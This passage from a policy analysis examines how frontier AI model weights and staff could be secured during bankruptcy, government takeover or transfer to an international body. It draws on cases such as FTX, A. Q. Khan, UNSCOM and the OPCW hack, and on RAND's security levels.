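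The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought shares in Anthropic before it collapsed, and in 2024 its bankruptcy estate sold them for about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer in the first round belonged to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic had reportedly ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. The shares carried no voting rights, according to press reports, and did not give the buyers Anthropic's model weights.

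A foreign company could avoid CFIUS review by structuring a deal like Inflection's, since hiring people and taking an ordinary licence doesn't normally count as buying or investing in a business. Export controls might still stop the deal. A 2021 law gives British ministers wider powers to review sales and licences of technology. In 2022 they used the law to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

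### The night FTX filed

FTX lost more than $400 million to thieves while authority over the company was in dispute. On 10 November 2022 the Securities Commission of the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, froze the assets of its local subsidiary, and a court appointed a liquidator. Early the next morning the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, handed control of the wider group to John Ray, a specialist in failed companies, and the group filed for chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware. The thieves began emptying FTX's digital wallets that night.

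Anyone with a wallet's private key can move the money in it, whatever a court has decided. Ray's team later reported that FTX had stored the keys to more than $100 million unencrypted on a server and kept no proper record of what some keys were for. As the balances fell, staff and advisers raced to move what was left. The secure storage they had arranged wasn't ready, so one adviser put several hundred million dollars in cryptocurrency on a USB device at his home.

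On 12 November the Bahamian commission ordered the subsidiary to transfer its digital assets to a wallet the commission controlled, saying this would protect customers and creditors. Within about a day, thieves, Ray's team and people acting for the commission had all moved money out of FTX. These transfers looked much the same to an outsider. On 17 November Ray's side told a court it had credible evidence that the Bahamian government had directed unauthorised access to FTX's systems. The two sides did not agree to cooperate until January 2023.

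In 2024 American prosecutors charged three people over a theft of the same size on the same dates. According to the indictment, the group tricked a phone company into moving an employee's number to their own phone, then used it to receive the login codes. The indictment doesn't name the victim, but press reports identified it as FTX. If those reports are right, ordinary criminals exploited weak security that had existed long before the bankruptcy.

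Unlike a lab whose weights have been copied, FTX knew of its loss quickly because its balances fell. Public transaction records also showed where the coins went.

### Contract terms for custody

No frontier lab is publicly known to have gone bankrupt, so contract terms for guarding weights in bankruptcy are untested. A bankrupt company's promises are also weak, because its managers can cancel many contracts, leaving the other side with a claim for damages that it may never collect in full. American courts also often refuse to enforce terms triggered only by a bankruptcy filing. A lab would therefore do better to adopt the terms below while it is solvent. If it later fails, its managers can ask the judge to include these terms in the first court orders, so that anyone who breaks them risks being held in contempt.

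An inventory of copies should include those held by cloud companies, licensees and testers, and show which key decrypts each copy. The lab can record a hash (a short code computed from the contents) for each file so that a buyer can search its own machines for matches. This search misses altered copies, including ones compressed to run on cheaper chips. Both sides should check the inventory when they sign the contract and again on the day of the handover.

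An export freeze would forbid anyone to copy the weights to any location not on the inventory between signing and handover. The contract has to allow exceptions, because customers still need the service and machines still fail, but it could require two named people to approve each one and record the reason. The companies could also agree to start the freeze when talks begin. In a deal like Cursor's, where the buyer already supplied computing power, a freeze that started at signing would come months too late.

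After an asset sale, an officer of the selling company can sign a certificate that the company has deleted its copies of the weights. The buyer then has grounds to sue if the certificate is false, and having to sign it may prompt the officer to search more carefully. The certificate can't cover copies the officer doesn't know about. In 2018 press reports revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica still had Facebook users' data after assuring Facebook that it had deleted the data. A buyer should ask for deletion logs and the right to inspect backups, though even these can't rule out earlier copying. In a hiring deal the buyer may lawfully keep its copy, so the contract should specify what happens to that copy when the licence ends.

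Each side should also name custodians to be responsible for the weights, and deputies in case they leave. The contract should say whose instructions the custodians follow if the chief executive resigns or two courts issue conflicting orders. The simplest rule is to leave the weights where they are, and copy nothing, until one court settles the matter. If the two sides distrust each other, they could appoint an outside custodian who knows enough to recognise an improper copy and has no prospect of a job with either company. Uber learned before closing its purchase of Otto that a founder still had Google's files, so the contract should also require custodians to report any third party's secrets they find.

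Securing the weights during a bankruptcy requires money that the lab's creditors can't reach. If the lab keeps a security fund in its own bank account, that money becomes part of the bankruptcy estate when the lab files. An independent agent could instead hold the fund in escrow, under an agreement that releases it only to pay for guards, engineers, storage and monitoring. If this took 15 people at $40,000 a month each, plus $400,000 a month for storage and monitoring, nine months would cost $9 million. That is small compared with the price of a frontier lab, but hard to raise once the lab can't make payroll.

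## Security clearances and foreign researchers in a government takeover

A government that takes over an AI lab may not be able to keep all the staff who are willing to stay, as a company that buys another usually can. Normally only US citizens can get a security clearance, and many researchers at American labs are foreign. If officials classified the model on the day of the takeover, they would shut out most of the foreign researchers indefinitely and most of the Americans for months.

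### What a clearance checks

A security clearance is a government decision that a person may see secrets up to a given level, such as Secret or Top Secret. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, and investigators check the answers. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, investigators may examine a person's jobs, finances, foreign contacts, travel, criminal record and drug use, and may interview employers, neighbours, friends and family. Officials then decide whether anything the investigators found would make the person disloyal, or easy to bribe or blackmail.

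A lab can sponsor its staff for security clearances once the government has approved it for classified work, but it cannot grant the clearances itself. The Director of National Intelligence sets the vetting rules for national security posts, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of the investigations.

A 1995 executive order reserves clearances for citizens, so even permanent residents don't qualify. One reason is that American investigators can't easily check police records or interview neighbours in a country that won't cooperate. The order allows an exception, called a Limited Access Authorization, for a foreign expert whose skills an agency needs. The authorization covers only a specific project, and investigators must be able to check the person's background for the last ten years. The expert also can't see anything the United States wouldn't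 share with their home country, which in practice excludes Chinese citizens from almost everything.

### How long clearances take

ClearanceJobs (2026), a careers site that publishes DCSA's figures, reported in March that employees of government contractors waited 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 days for a Secret clearance. In a later update, it put the waits at 243 and 197 days. More than half of the 243 days came after the investigation, while officials decided whether to grant the clearance.

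Waits across the whole government are shorter. The Performance Accountability Council oversees vetting reform, and its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives an average of 148 days in early 2026 for high-risk posts, including those that need Top Secret clearance. That is down from 205 days the quarter before, but the target is 75. The average excludes the slowest tenth of cases. A lab's staff would probably face the longer contractor wait unless the government made them federal employees.

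These figures are approximate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found official clearance statistics inaccurate or incomplete. The Performance Accountability Council's main report puts DCSA's backlog in the spring of 2026 at 121,000 cases, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000. Either way, another 2,000 cases from one lab would add less than 2%, so the wait would depend mostly on whether officials gave the lab's cases priority.

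The government can also let people start work before their checks are complete. About 80% of the workers it vets start on a preliminary decision, according to the council, though only about half of agencies supplied data. For high-risk posts, this decision recently took about 24 days. In January 2025 President Trump went further by authorising interim Top Secret access for some officials for up to six months. Homeland Security Newswire relays a report that one White House aide, who may have been among them, worked for more than a year without completing the normal process. The AEC's emergency clearances in the 1940s carried the same risk.

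### How many researchers are foreign

The labs don't publish the nationalities of their staff, so the best figures describe the wider field. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure includes immigrants who have become citizens, and could include Americans who studied abroad, so it isn't the share who would fail to qualify for a clearance.

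Just Security also cites the Global AI Talent Tracker of MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy. According to the tracker, 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier. In the tracker's edition for 2022, the share was 38% among top researchers at American institutions and 47% worldwide, so the newer figure may describe a narrower group than Just Security suggests. The tracker records where people studied, which is only a rough guide to their citizenship.

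The evidence from inside the labs is anecdotal. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report for the consultancy Gladstone AI, quotes an unnamed senior researcher who said that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad and that a "pretty high portion" of lab employees were Chinese nationals.

### Deemed exports and technology control plans

Even without classifying anything, the government can restrict what foreign staff see. Under US export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". An engineer in San Francisco may therefore need a licence from the Commerce Department to show a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague.

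The export rules don't treat permanent residents or refugees as foreign persons, so a Chinese engineer with a green card can generally work with export-controlled technology, but can't get a security clearance. A government taking over a lab would have to decide whether to follow the clearance rule or the export rule, and the choice could affect hundreds of people.

Firms that handle controlled technology usually write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what and under which conditions. The Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-checks. In most industries, the firm keeps a log of who opened which file. Just Security points out that this isn't enough for an AI lab, because a model can produce controlled information that no file contains. The lab also needs to record what employees ask its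 internal models and how the models answer.

Some staff will still need licences. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the department decides. Exceptions let nationals of partner countries see some technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under separate rules for military technology, the policy is to refuse them licences.

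### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence to provide either of two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The Straits Times quoted the letter in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited his legal powers, but did not explain the specific danger.

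According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. It argued that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

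The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, on Mondaq. For the next four days, foreign employees could apparently use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which was built for the public. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

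In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that export controls did not cover remote use of cloud software if the supplier transferred no technology or source code. In his letter, Lutnick instead treated remote use of a model as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

Anthropic kept custody of the weights throughout the suspension. The government needed only a letter to stop the company's foreign staff from using its newest models, so a similar order could take effect on the first day of a takeover. Such an order could also hinder security work. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company's foreign engineers presumably could not test that filter on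 Fable without a licence. Anthropic has not said how many employees lost access.

### Excluding staff by nationality

According to a report by The Information, cited by Just Security, members of the administration had already suggested a broader ban that would bar foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but the industry's objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI in early June. In January, eleven senators had asked the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories. New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reports that about 3,200 Chinese nationals received approval to work there in the 2024 fiscal year.

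The senators argue that vetting can't solve the problem, because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services and the state intimidates people abroad. An honest researcher could pass every check and then, a year later, receive a threat against a relative in China that no investigation could have found beforehand. A ban is also quick, because the lab only needs to check passports.

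Harris and Harris make the most detailed case that this danger is real. Intelligence professionals told them that China's government pressures researchers in steps, starting with relatives' healthcare or careers and ending with confiscation, imprisonment and intimidation on American soil. Lab researchers told them that some valuable ideas take only ten minutes to explain to another expert, so one person under pressure could do serious damage. A former defence official thought that all the frontier labs had almost certainly been severely penetrated.

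These sources are anonymous, and many work in security, where people see more spies than loyal employees. Their account also weakens the case for a ban based on passports. Harris and Harris report that China's government also pressures American citizens of Chinese origin who have family or money in China, and a ban on foreign nationals would leave those people in place. Extending the ban by ancestry would be discriminatory and almost certainly unlawful. Harris and Harris don't propose a ban. They call Chinese researchers invaluable and want the government to find ways to vet and hire top foreign talent.

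A ban would also push out people who already know the lab's methods, and some of them would go home or join rivals.

### Qian Xuesen

The best-known example of this harm is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who came to the United States in 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and held a clearance during the Second World War. The government withdrew it in 1950, after the FBI accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied this, and no public evidence shows that he was a spy.

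Qian could no longer do much of his work and tried to leave for China. Officials seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. They later ordered his deportation but would not let him leave, hoping that what he knew would become outdated. He left in September 1955, after talks between the two governments that also covered Americans held in China. Dan Kimball, a former Secretary of the Navy, called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian went on to lead the development of China's missiles, including the one used in the nuclear test of October 1966.

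China might have built missiles without Qian Xuesen. It had other foreign-trained engineers and, until 1960, help from the Soviet Union, which supplied a missile developed from the V-2. US officials had given Qian a clearance while he was a Chinese citizen, and they removed him because of his alleged politics rather than his nationality. But Qian had to build up a missile programme in a country with little modern industry, whereas an AI researcher who returned to China today could join a company that already had chips, data and experienced colleagues.

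### Grading checks by access

Just Security proposes matching the checks to what each person can access. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names screened against government lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about their travel, business ties and contacts abroad. The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would undergo an investigation similar to the one for a security clearance, followed by continuous monitoring.

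The main argument for graded vetting is that it concentrates effort on the people who could do the most harm, whatever their nationality. A nationality rule would not have stopped the two Army sergeants who took atomic papers from Los Alamos. Graded vetting also gives foreign researchers a reason to stay, because they can earn more access.

Like other limits on access, graded vetting protects weights better than know-how. It also must rely on incomplete information about people who grew up abroad. Harris and Harris say that even the government's clearance process makes little use of public online sources and doesn't necessarily use all the data the government already holds.

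A lab has even less information, and state law limits how it can use outside investigators. In California, an employer that commissions a background report must get the employee's written consent and offer them a copy. Just Security cites testimony that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company can't sensibly show a suspected spy its evidence. The government could instead keep the evidence and advise the lab whether to grant access.

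The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies by 3 October to help secure the most advanced AI. The help "may include" assistance with vetting staff, but the memorandum does not require the government to vet anyone. It also calls for a reserve of AI experts outside government who could help with national security problems. Experts cleared in advance could fill some staffing gaps after a takeover, though they would still have to learn how the lab's systems work.

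A lab can rely on its own graded vetting while the model remains unclassified, but once the government classifies the weights, even thorough vetting cannot substitute for a clearance.

### Separate cleared and uncleared teams

A third policy would divide the lab. Cleared citizens would run the government's model at a closed site, and everyone else would continue research that doesn't need it. Defence contractors have long worked this way. Nobody would have to lose their job over their nationality, so the government could protect the model without losing hundreds of experts to competitors. Foreign researchers could still study smaller models, build tools and publish. Limited Access Authorizations could let a few of them work on classified projects, and Harris and Harris want the government to expand that scheme aggressively.

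However, while the uncleared researchers can send their ideas to the closed site, the cleared team can't tell them how those ideas performed on the secret model. If the cleared team found a dangerous flaw, the person best able to fix it might not be allowed to hear about it. The division would also be hard to impose on people who already know how the model works, because former colleagues will be tempted to ask them for help.

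### Who could work on the first day

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a government takes over a lab with 2,000 staff, 800 of them foreign nationals, and a clearance takes six months. Of the staff, 1,500 never touch the most sensitive systems, 440 use unreleased models or run dangerous tests, and 60 can copy the weights or switch off safeguards. Foreign nationals make up 40% of each group. Only 5% of each group already has a clearance, which is 75, 22 and 3 people respectively.

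The table uses assumed times for graded vetting: less than a day for the basic check, a month for the questions about foreign ties, and six months for the full investigation. Staff who already have a clearance can start at once. With separate teams, the cleared team takes over all 500 sensitive jobs. The table makes no allowance for staff who fail vetting or resign.

| Policy | At work on the first day | Of the 60 who handle the weights, on the first day | After six months |
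|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude foreign nationals; citizens need no clearance | 1,200 | 36 | 1,200 at work, 36 handling the weights |
| Exclude foreign nationals; citizens need a clearance | 100 | 3 | 1,200 at work, 36 handling the weights |
| Graded vetting | 1,525 | 3 | 2,000 at work, 60 handling the weights |
| Separate teams | 2,000, but only 25 in the cleared team | 3 | 2,000 at work, 300 of them in the cleared team, 36 handling the weights |

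Excluding foreign nationals without requiring clearances leaves the most people with access to the weights at first, but the lab permanently loses 800 staff, including 24 of the 60 who know the most sensitive systems. The other 36, who are citizens, keep their access to those systems without any new checks. If 300 of the foreign nationals were permanent residents and the government followed the export rules, it would exclude 500 people instead of 800.

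Graded vetting keeps far more people at work, but for six months only three of them can handle the weights. At 40 hours a week each, they would cover only 120 of the 168 hours in a week, even without illness or holidays. Separate teams have the same shortage. If clearance took 243 days, as Top Secret clearance recently did for contractors, the shortage would last about two months longer.

Provisional access after 24 days would shorten the gap, but it would give people with incomplete checks the most dangerous access in the lab during the exposure window. Starting the full checks on the 60 before the takeover would be safer, and officials could probably expedite so few cases. However, staff and anyone watching them might infer from 60 applications by one lab's most trusted engineers that a takeover was coming.

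## Transfers to an international body

A government that takes over a lab can apply one set of vetting rules to everyone. An international body employs people from several countries, and some of them may feel loyal or owe legal duties to their home governments. Member states may spy on the body, or use its staff to spy on others. The model also has to be stored in some country, whose police and soldiers could overpower any guards the body employed.

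No general rule requires states to accept one another's security clearances, so close allies make agreements to do so. Within NATO, for example, each government vets its own nationals for access to alliance secrets and the others accept the result, so every member depends on the vetting done by the least careful government. A body that included both the United States and China would have no such agreement to build on.

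The closest historical cases involve nuclear and chemical weapons.

### A. Q. Khan and Urenco

In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium together in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Their joint company, Urenco, had a plant at Almelo in the Netherlands and passed some of its research to FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam. In 1972 FDO hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who knew German. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo translating German centrifuge designs into Dutch. The partnership had created this job because engineers in one country needed to read another country's designs.

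Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 and kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for information, according to *Part 1* (2021) of an online history of the affair. Pakistan also bought 6,200 steel tubes, probably for centrifuges, and Khan visited the factory that made them. He could still travel to the Netherlands because the seriousness of what he had done was not yet known.

A Dutch government inquiry concluded in 1979 that Khan had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges, probably including how to make the 4-M, then a very advanced model. According to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a Dutch website on nuclear energy, the government kept the report from parliament until a radio programme revealed its contents. The designs spread well beyond Pakistan. Khan confessed in 2004 to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran. Diplomats said centrifuge equipment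 found in Libya was clearly based on designs from Urenco's Dutch unit and its German affiliate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*.

Urenco's other owners depended on the Dutch to investigate. In January 1980 a British MP, Tam Dalyell, asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain about the breach. Thatcher replied that the Dutch inquiry had examined how far Dutch officials understood the significance of Khan's activities. She said she had a confidential copy of the report but could not discuss its findings (Hansard, 1980).

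A national programme with a careless subcontractor could have leaked the same designs. The partnership made matters worse by giving Khan access to German as well as Dutch work, and by making Britain and Germany rely on another government's vetting. Better vetting might not have stopped him. *Part 1* argues that officials should not have relied on clearances to prevent the spread of nuclear technology, because clearances served a different purpose. In a report for Greenpeace, *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology*, Boer, van der Keur and others (2004) also blame former teachers and colleagues who helped him, some unwittingly.

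### American intelligence and UNSCOM

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. It borrowed most of its experts from governments and also needed help from their intelligence services, because Iraq was hiding weapons and documents.

UNSCOM agreed to some eavesdropping. Israel supplied scanners for listening to Iraqi security units and Britain helped decipher the recordings, according to TIME. Accounts differ on who was in charge. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said the UN inspectors ran the programme. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, agreed about the early years but said the United States took over in March 1998, according to Global Policy Forum. The Americans gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

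Gellman (1999) reported a second operation in *The Washington Post*, in which American intelligence services had for three years placed agents and equipment in UNSCOM's teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. He cited government employees and classified documents. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* records that the White House and the State Department refused to comment directly, while Ekeus, his successor Richard Butler and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing of such an operation. Unlike the first operation, which is well established, the account of this one depends mainly on Gellman's sources.

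The United States used UNSCOM to spy, but a member of an international AI body could use the same method to steal from the body. The member's engineers might install monitoring software that everyone had agreed to and make it send data home as well. Unless the body had its own experts to check the software, it would have to trust whoever supplied it.

Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports gave that accusation better grounds. In January 1999, *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) described fears at the UN that the scandal would damage other disarmament work. UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq the month before and never returned. The UN replaced UNSCOM with a new body that employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments, so they had only one employer. Direct employment can't stop a government from approaching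 its own citizens, however.

### The attempted hack of the OPCW

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that states comply with the treaty banning chemical weapons. In April 2018 it was analysing the nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. Britain blamed the attack on Russia, an OPCW member.

On 13 April, Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped a team from the GRU, its Russian counterpart. The team had parked a car full of electronic equipment at a hotel next to the OPCW to break into its computer system, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* (2018). The Netherlands expelled four Russians. DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018) reports that a Russian spokeswoman dismissed the accusations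 as "big fantasies". The Dutch named the four men and published details of their equipment, which makes the denial hard to believe.

OPCW (2018) acknowledges that the Netherlands, as host, is responsible for protecting the OPCW's headquarters. This arrangement worked well in April 2018, but it would not protect the OPCW from the host itself, and it lets the host decide what to tell the OPCW. Dutch officials briefed the director-general on 4 October, nearly six months after the operation, although he may have heard about it earlier.

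### Incirlik and seizure by the host

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of Turkey's armed forces tried to overthrow the government. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016) cites unofficial reports that the United States stored about 50 nuclear bombs at Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey that American and Turkish forces share. American troops guarded the bombs, which were reportedly kept in underground vaults.

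Some of the plotters operated from the same base. A Turkish tanker aircraft took off from Incirlik to refuel the jets that bombed parliament, according to *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016). The base's Turkish commander asked the Americans for asylum, but they refused, and the Turkish authorities later arrested him. The government cut off power to the base, which ran on generators for about six days.

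There is no evidence that anyone tried to take the bombs. According to Fighter Sweep, a spokesman for American forces in Europe said nobody had challenged US control of its assets. Incirlik is therefore evidence of how quickly a host can become unreliable, but not of how well the guards would have resisted an attack. The United States had about 2,500 troops in all of Turkey, far fewer than the Turkish army had.

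An international body would probably have an agreement with its host that made its premises inviolable, as the UN's do. A seizure would then be unlawful but still possible. The host could also stop the model by cutting off the site's electricity. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects the largest training cluster of 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people uses. Generators could hardly supply that much power for six days.

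Encrypting the weights would make the model harder to take. But ordinary servers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so soldiers who captured a working data centre might be able to copy the weights from its memory. To prevent this, the staff would need to shut the servers down before the soldiers reached the machines.

### Security terms in three proposals

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose an international laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models its project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain,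 Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

| | Hausenloy and colleagues | Belfield | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights sit | One site, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore | In the United States, with possible copies at licensed organisations in member countries | In founding members' data centres, half of them in the United States; encrypted, with parts held by each founder |
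| Who guards them | Security patrols, with no state named | American security agencies | No details |
| How staff are vetted | Background checks and monitoring of their lives outside work | Strict government vetting, possibly with citizenship rules | No details |
| If the host or a major member defects | No specific terms | Allies can object or withdraw | Founders can use kill switches, and decryption needs two thirds of them |

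A neutral host might seem less likely than a superpower to seize the model, but it would also be less able to stop a superpower from seizing it. Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss either danger in their security provisions. They accept that including more countries may weaken security, and suggest that many states could join the ban on other projects while only a few take part in the most advanced research.

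Belfield's plan puts the model under American guard from the start, so the United States would not need to seize it. The allies would have bargaining power because they supply chips, energy and researchers. This power might deter the United States from excluding them while it still needed those supplies, but it would be less useful once the model was finished. Sending copies to licensed organisations would give the allies something to keep, but would also create more places to guard. Belfield compares this to shipping uranium fuel to power stations, and suggests that an international agency could monitor the copies.

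Forethought pays most attention to defection. If technically feasible, the weights would be encrypted under a threshold scheme that requires six of the nine founders to agree before anyone could decrypt them, so the United States could not do so alone. A decision to release the weights would need a two-thirds majority, which the United States could block with its 52% of the votes. But under the encryption rule, six other founders could decrypt the weights without it. A final treaty would need to reconcile the two rules.

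The kill switches would protect against seizure but create a risk of loss or disruption. Forethought would give the leaders of all founding members access to the switches, but doesn't specify whether one leader could use them alone. If one leader could, an intruder in any of the nine governments might be able to shut down the project. If several leaders had to agree, they might be too slow to stop a host that was already breaking in.

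Recent proposals for international AI projects are not always more detailed about security than earlier ones. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a group of middle powers build frontier models at a few shared sites. It warns that a foreign company hosting the computers could tamper with the model or cut off access. A member state hosting a site could do the same, but the blueprint has no terms for guards, vetting or defection.

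### Does wider membership make theft more likely?

More members mean more people with access, more contractors and more governments that an attacker could infiltrate. The Khan affair supports this, as does the case of Klaus Fuchs, whom Britain had vetted before he joined the American bomb project. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that participants in a joint safety project could copy a model's weights or learn enough to reproduce it, and suggests restricting membership. Belfield judges an allied project to be less secure than a national one but more secure than a private one, though he points out that several of the Soviet Union's atomic spies were American.

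Sharing custody may still make it harder for one state to seize control. Urenco has an enrichment plant in each of its three founding countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), so a country that sent in its police could seize only the plant on its own territory. But a host that seized a single data centre could get the entire model, unless the weights there were encrypted and the host lacked the key.

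Members would also need proof that their partners were not making secret copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping the weights at a few sites where another party can verify the security, including protection against insiders. But inspectors who learn how a site is protected also learn where it is weak. Gekker and colleagues suggest that hardware which controls access to the weights could help members verify each other's promises, but all members would then depend on that hardware being secure.

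The claim that wider membership would reduce rivals' reasons to steal has less support. Belfield argues that other states would be less afraid of a surprise attack from a joint project, since its leaders would have to persuade several governments. Forethought proposes giving non-members a share of the profits and online access to the model, provided they did not attack members or train large models without permission. But Russia tried to hack the OPCW while it was a member, and the United States apparently exploited UNSCOM despite being one of its main supporters. Neither state was seeking technology that the body offered to share, so these cases don't rule out the argument. A state might also want its own copy of a model because its partners could not switch that copy off.

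An example with invented numbers shows how large the deterrent effect would have to be. Suppose outside rivals create a 4% yearly risk of theft, and each member adds 0.3 percentage points through its own staff and contractors. A national project then faces a total risk of 4.3%, and a nine-member project 6.7%. The larger project would be as safe as the national one only if sharing the benefits cut the risk from outsiders by 60%, to 1.6%.

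A project could try to gain some of this deterrent effect while adding fewer routes to the weights, by sharing the model's benefits widely but restricting access to the weights. Forethought's offer to non-members follows this approach, although countries that could query the model over the internet could also try to distil it.

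## Securing a lab against state attackers before the transfer

An international body, corporate buyer or government that received a frontier model would inherit the security weaknesses of the lab that built it. If a foreign intelligence service had already copied the weights, the new holder's security could not undo the theft. A lab can reduce this danger by strengthening its defences before the transfer. To resist states, it would have to reach the upper levels of RAND's security scale.

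*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attackers that an SL5 lab must withstand. Their operations are comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion, skills years ahead of anything public, and access that a state has built up over decades. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, and covers only the measures that take longest to prepare.

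### What changes between SL3 and SL5

The table shows what RAND added at each level in 2024. Each level also includes all the measures from lower levels. The numbers are examples or rough minimums, and RAND warns that they don't amount to a complete standard.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | A few centrally managed locations | Protected machines, physically separate from other systems | A fully isolated network, except for copies that serve customers |
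| People with access | 100 through an interface that limits output, 50 directly on an isolated network, 20 able to make copies | No one or two people can reach the machines without further approval | Everyone works under supervision |
| Outgoing data | Under 1% of the weights a year for some research access | Under 5% a year across all connections, enforced by hardware | At most 50 GB a month from the isolated network |
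| Hardware | Machines with no less secure uses | Audited devices; confidential computing | Mathematical proof that key components work correctly; very few trusted suppliers |
| Site | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints; regular sweeps | More guards; no phones or laptops near the machines | Routine device inspections; strong protection against leaking signals |
| Testing | A skilled outside team with staff logins and source code | A team with experience of foreign intelligence services | Active search for undiscovered flaws |
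| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

An independent layer should still protect the weights if every other layer fails. RAND asks for two such layers at SL3 because the attacker may be an employee, or may know of a flaw the lab has not found. States may know of many such flaws, so the number rises to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

A lab can restrict access to the weights and still let researchers use the model. At SL3, most researchers would work through software that runs the model but doesn't let them read the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless a lab cut that number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

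Confidential computing protects weights while a model is running. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, where it runs only approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a strategic next step, and the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth in importance. But Thiergart and colleagues judge that current commercial AI chips fall short of SL5. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection depends on the server's main processor, and vendors don't promise security against physical attacks. Chip makers need years to add stronger protections, so a lab has to ask for them before a takeover is announced.

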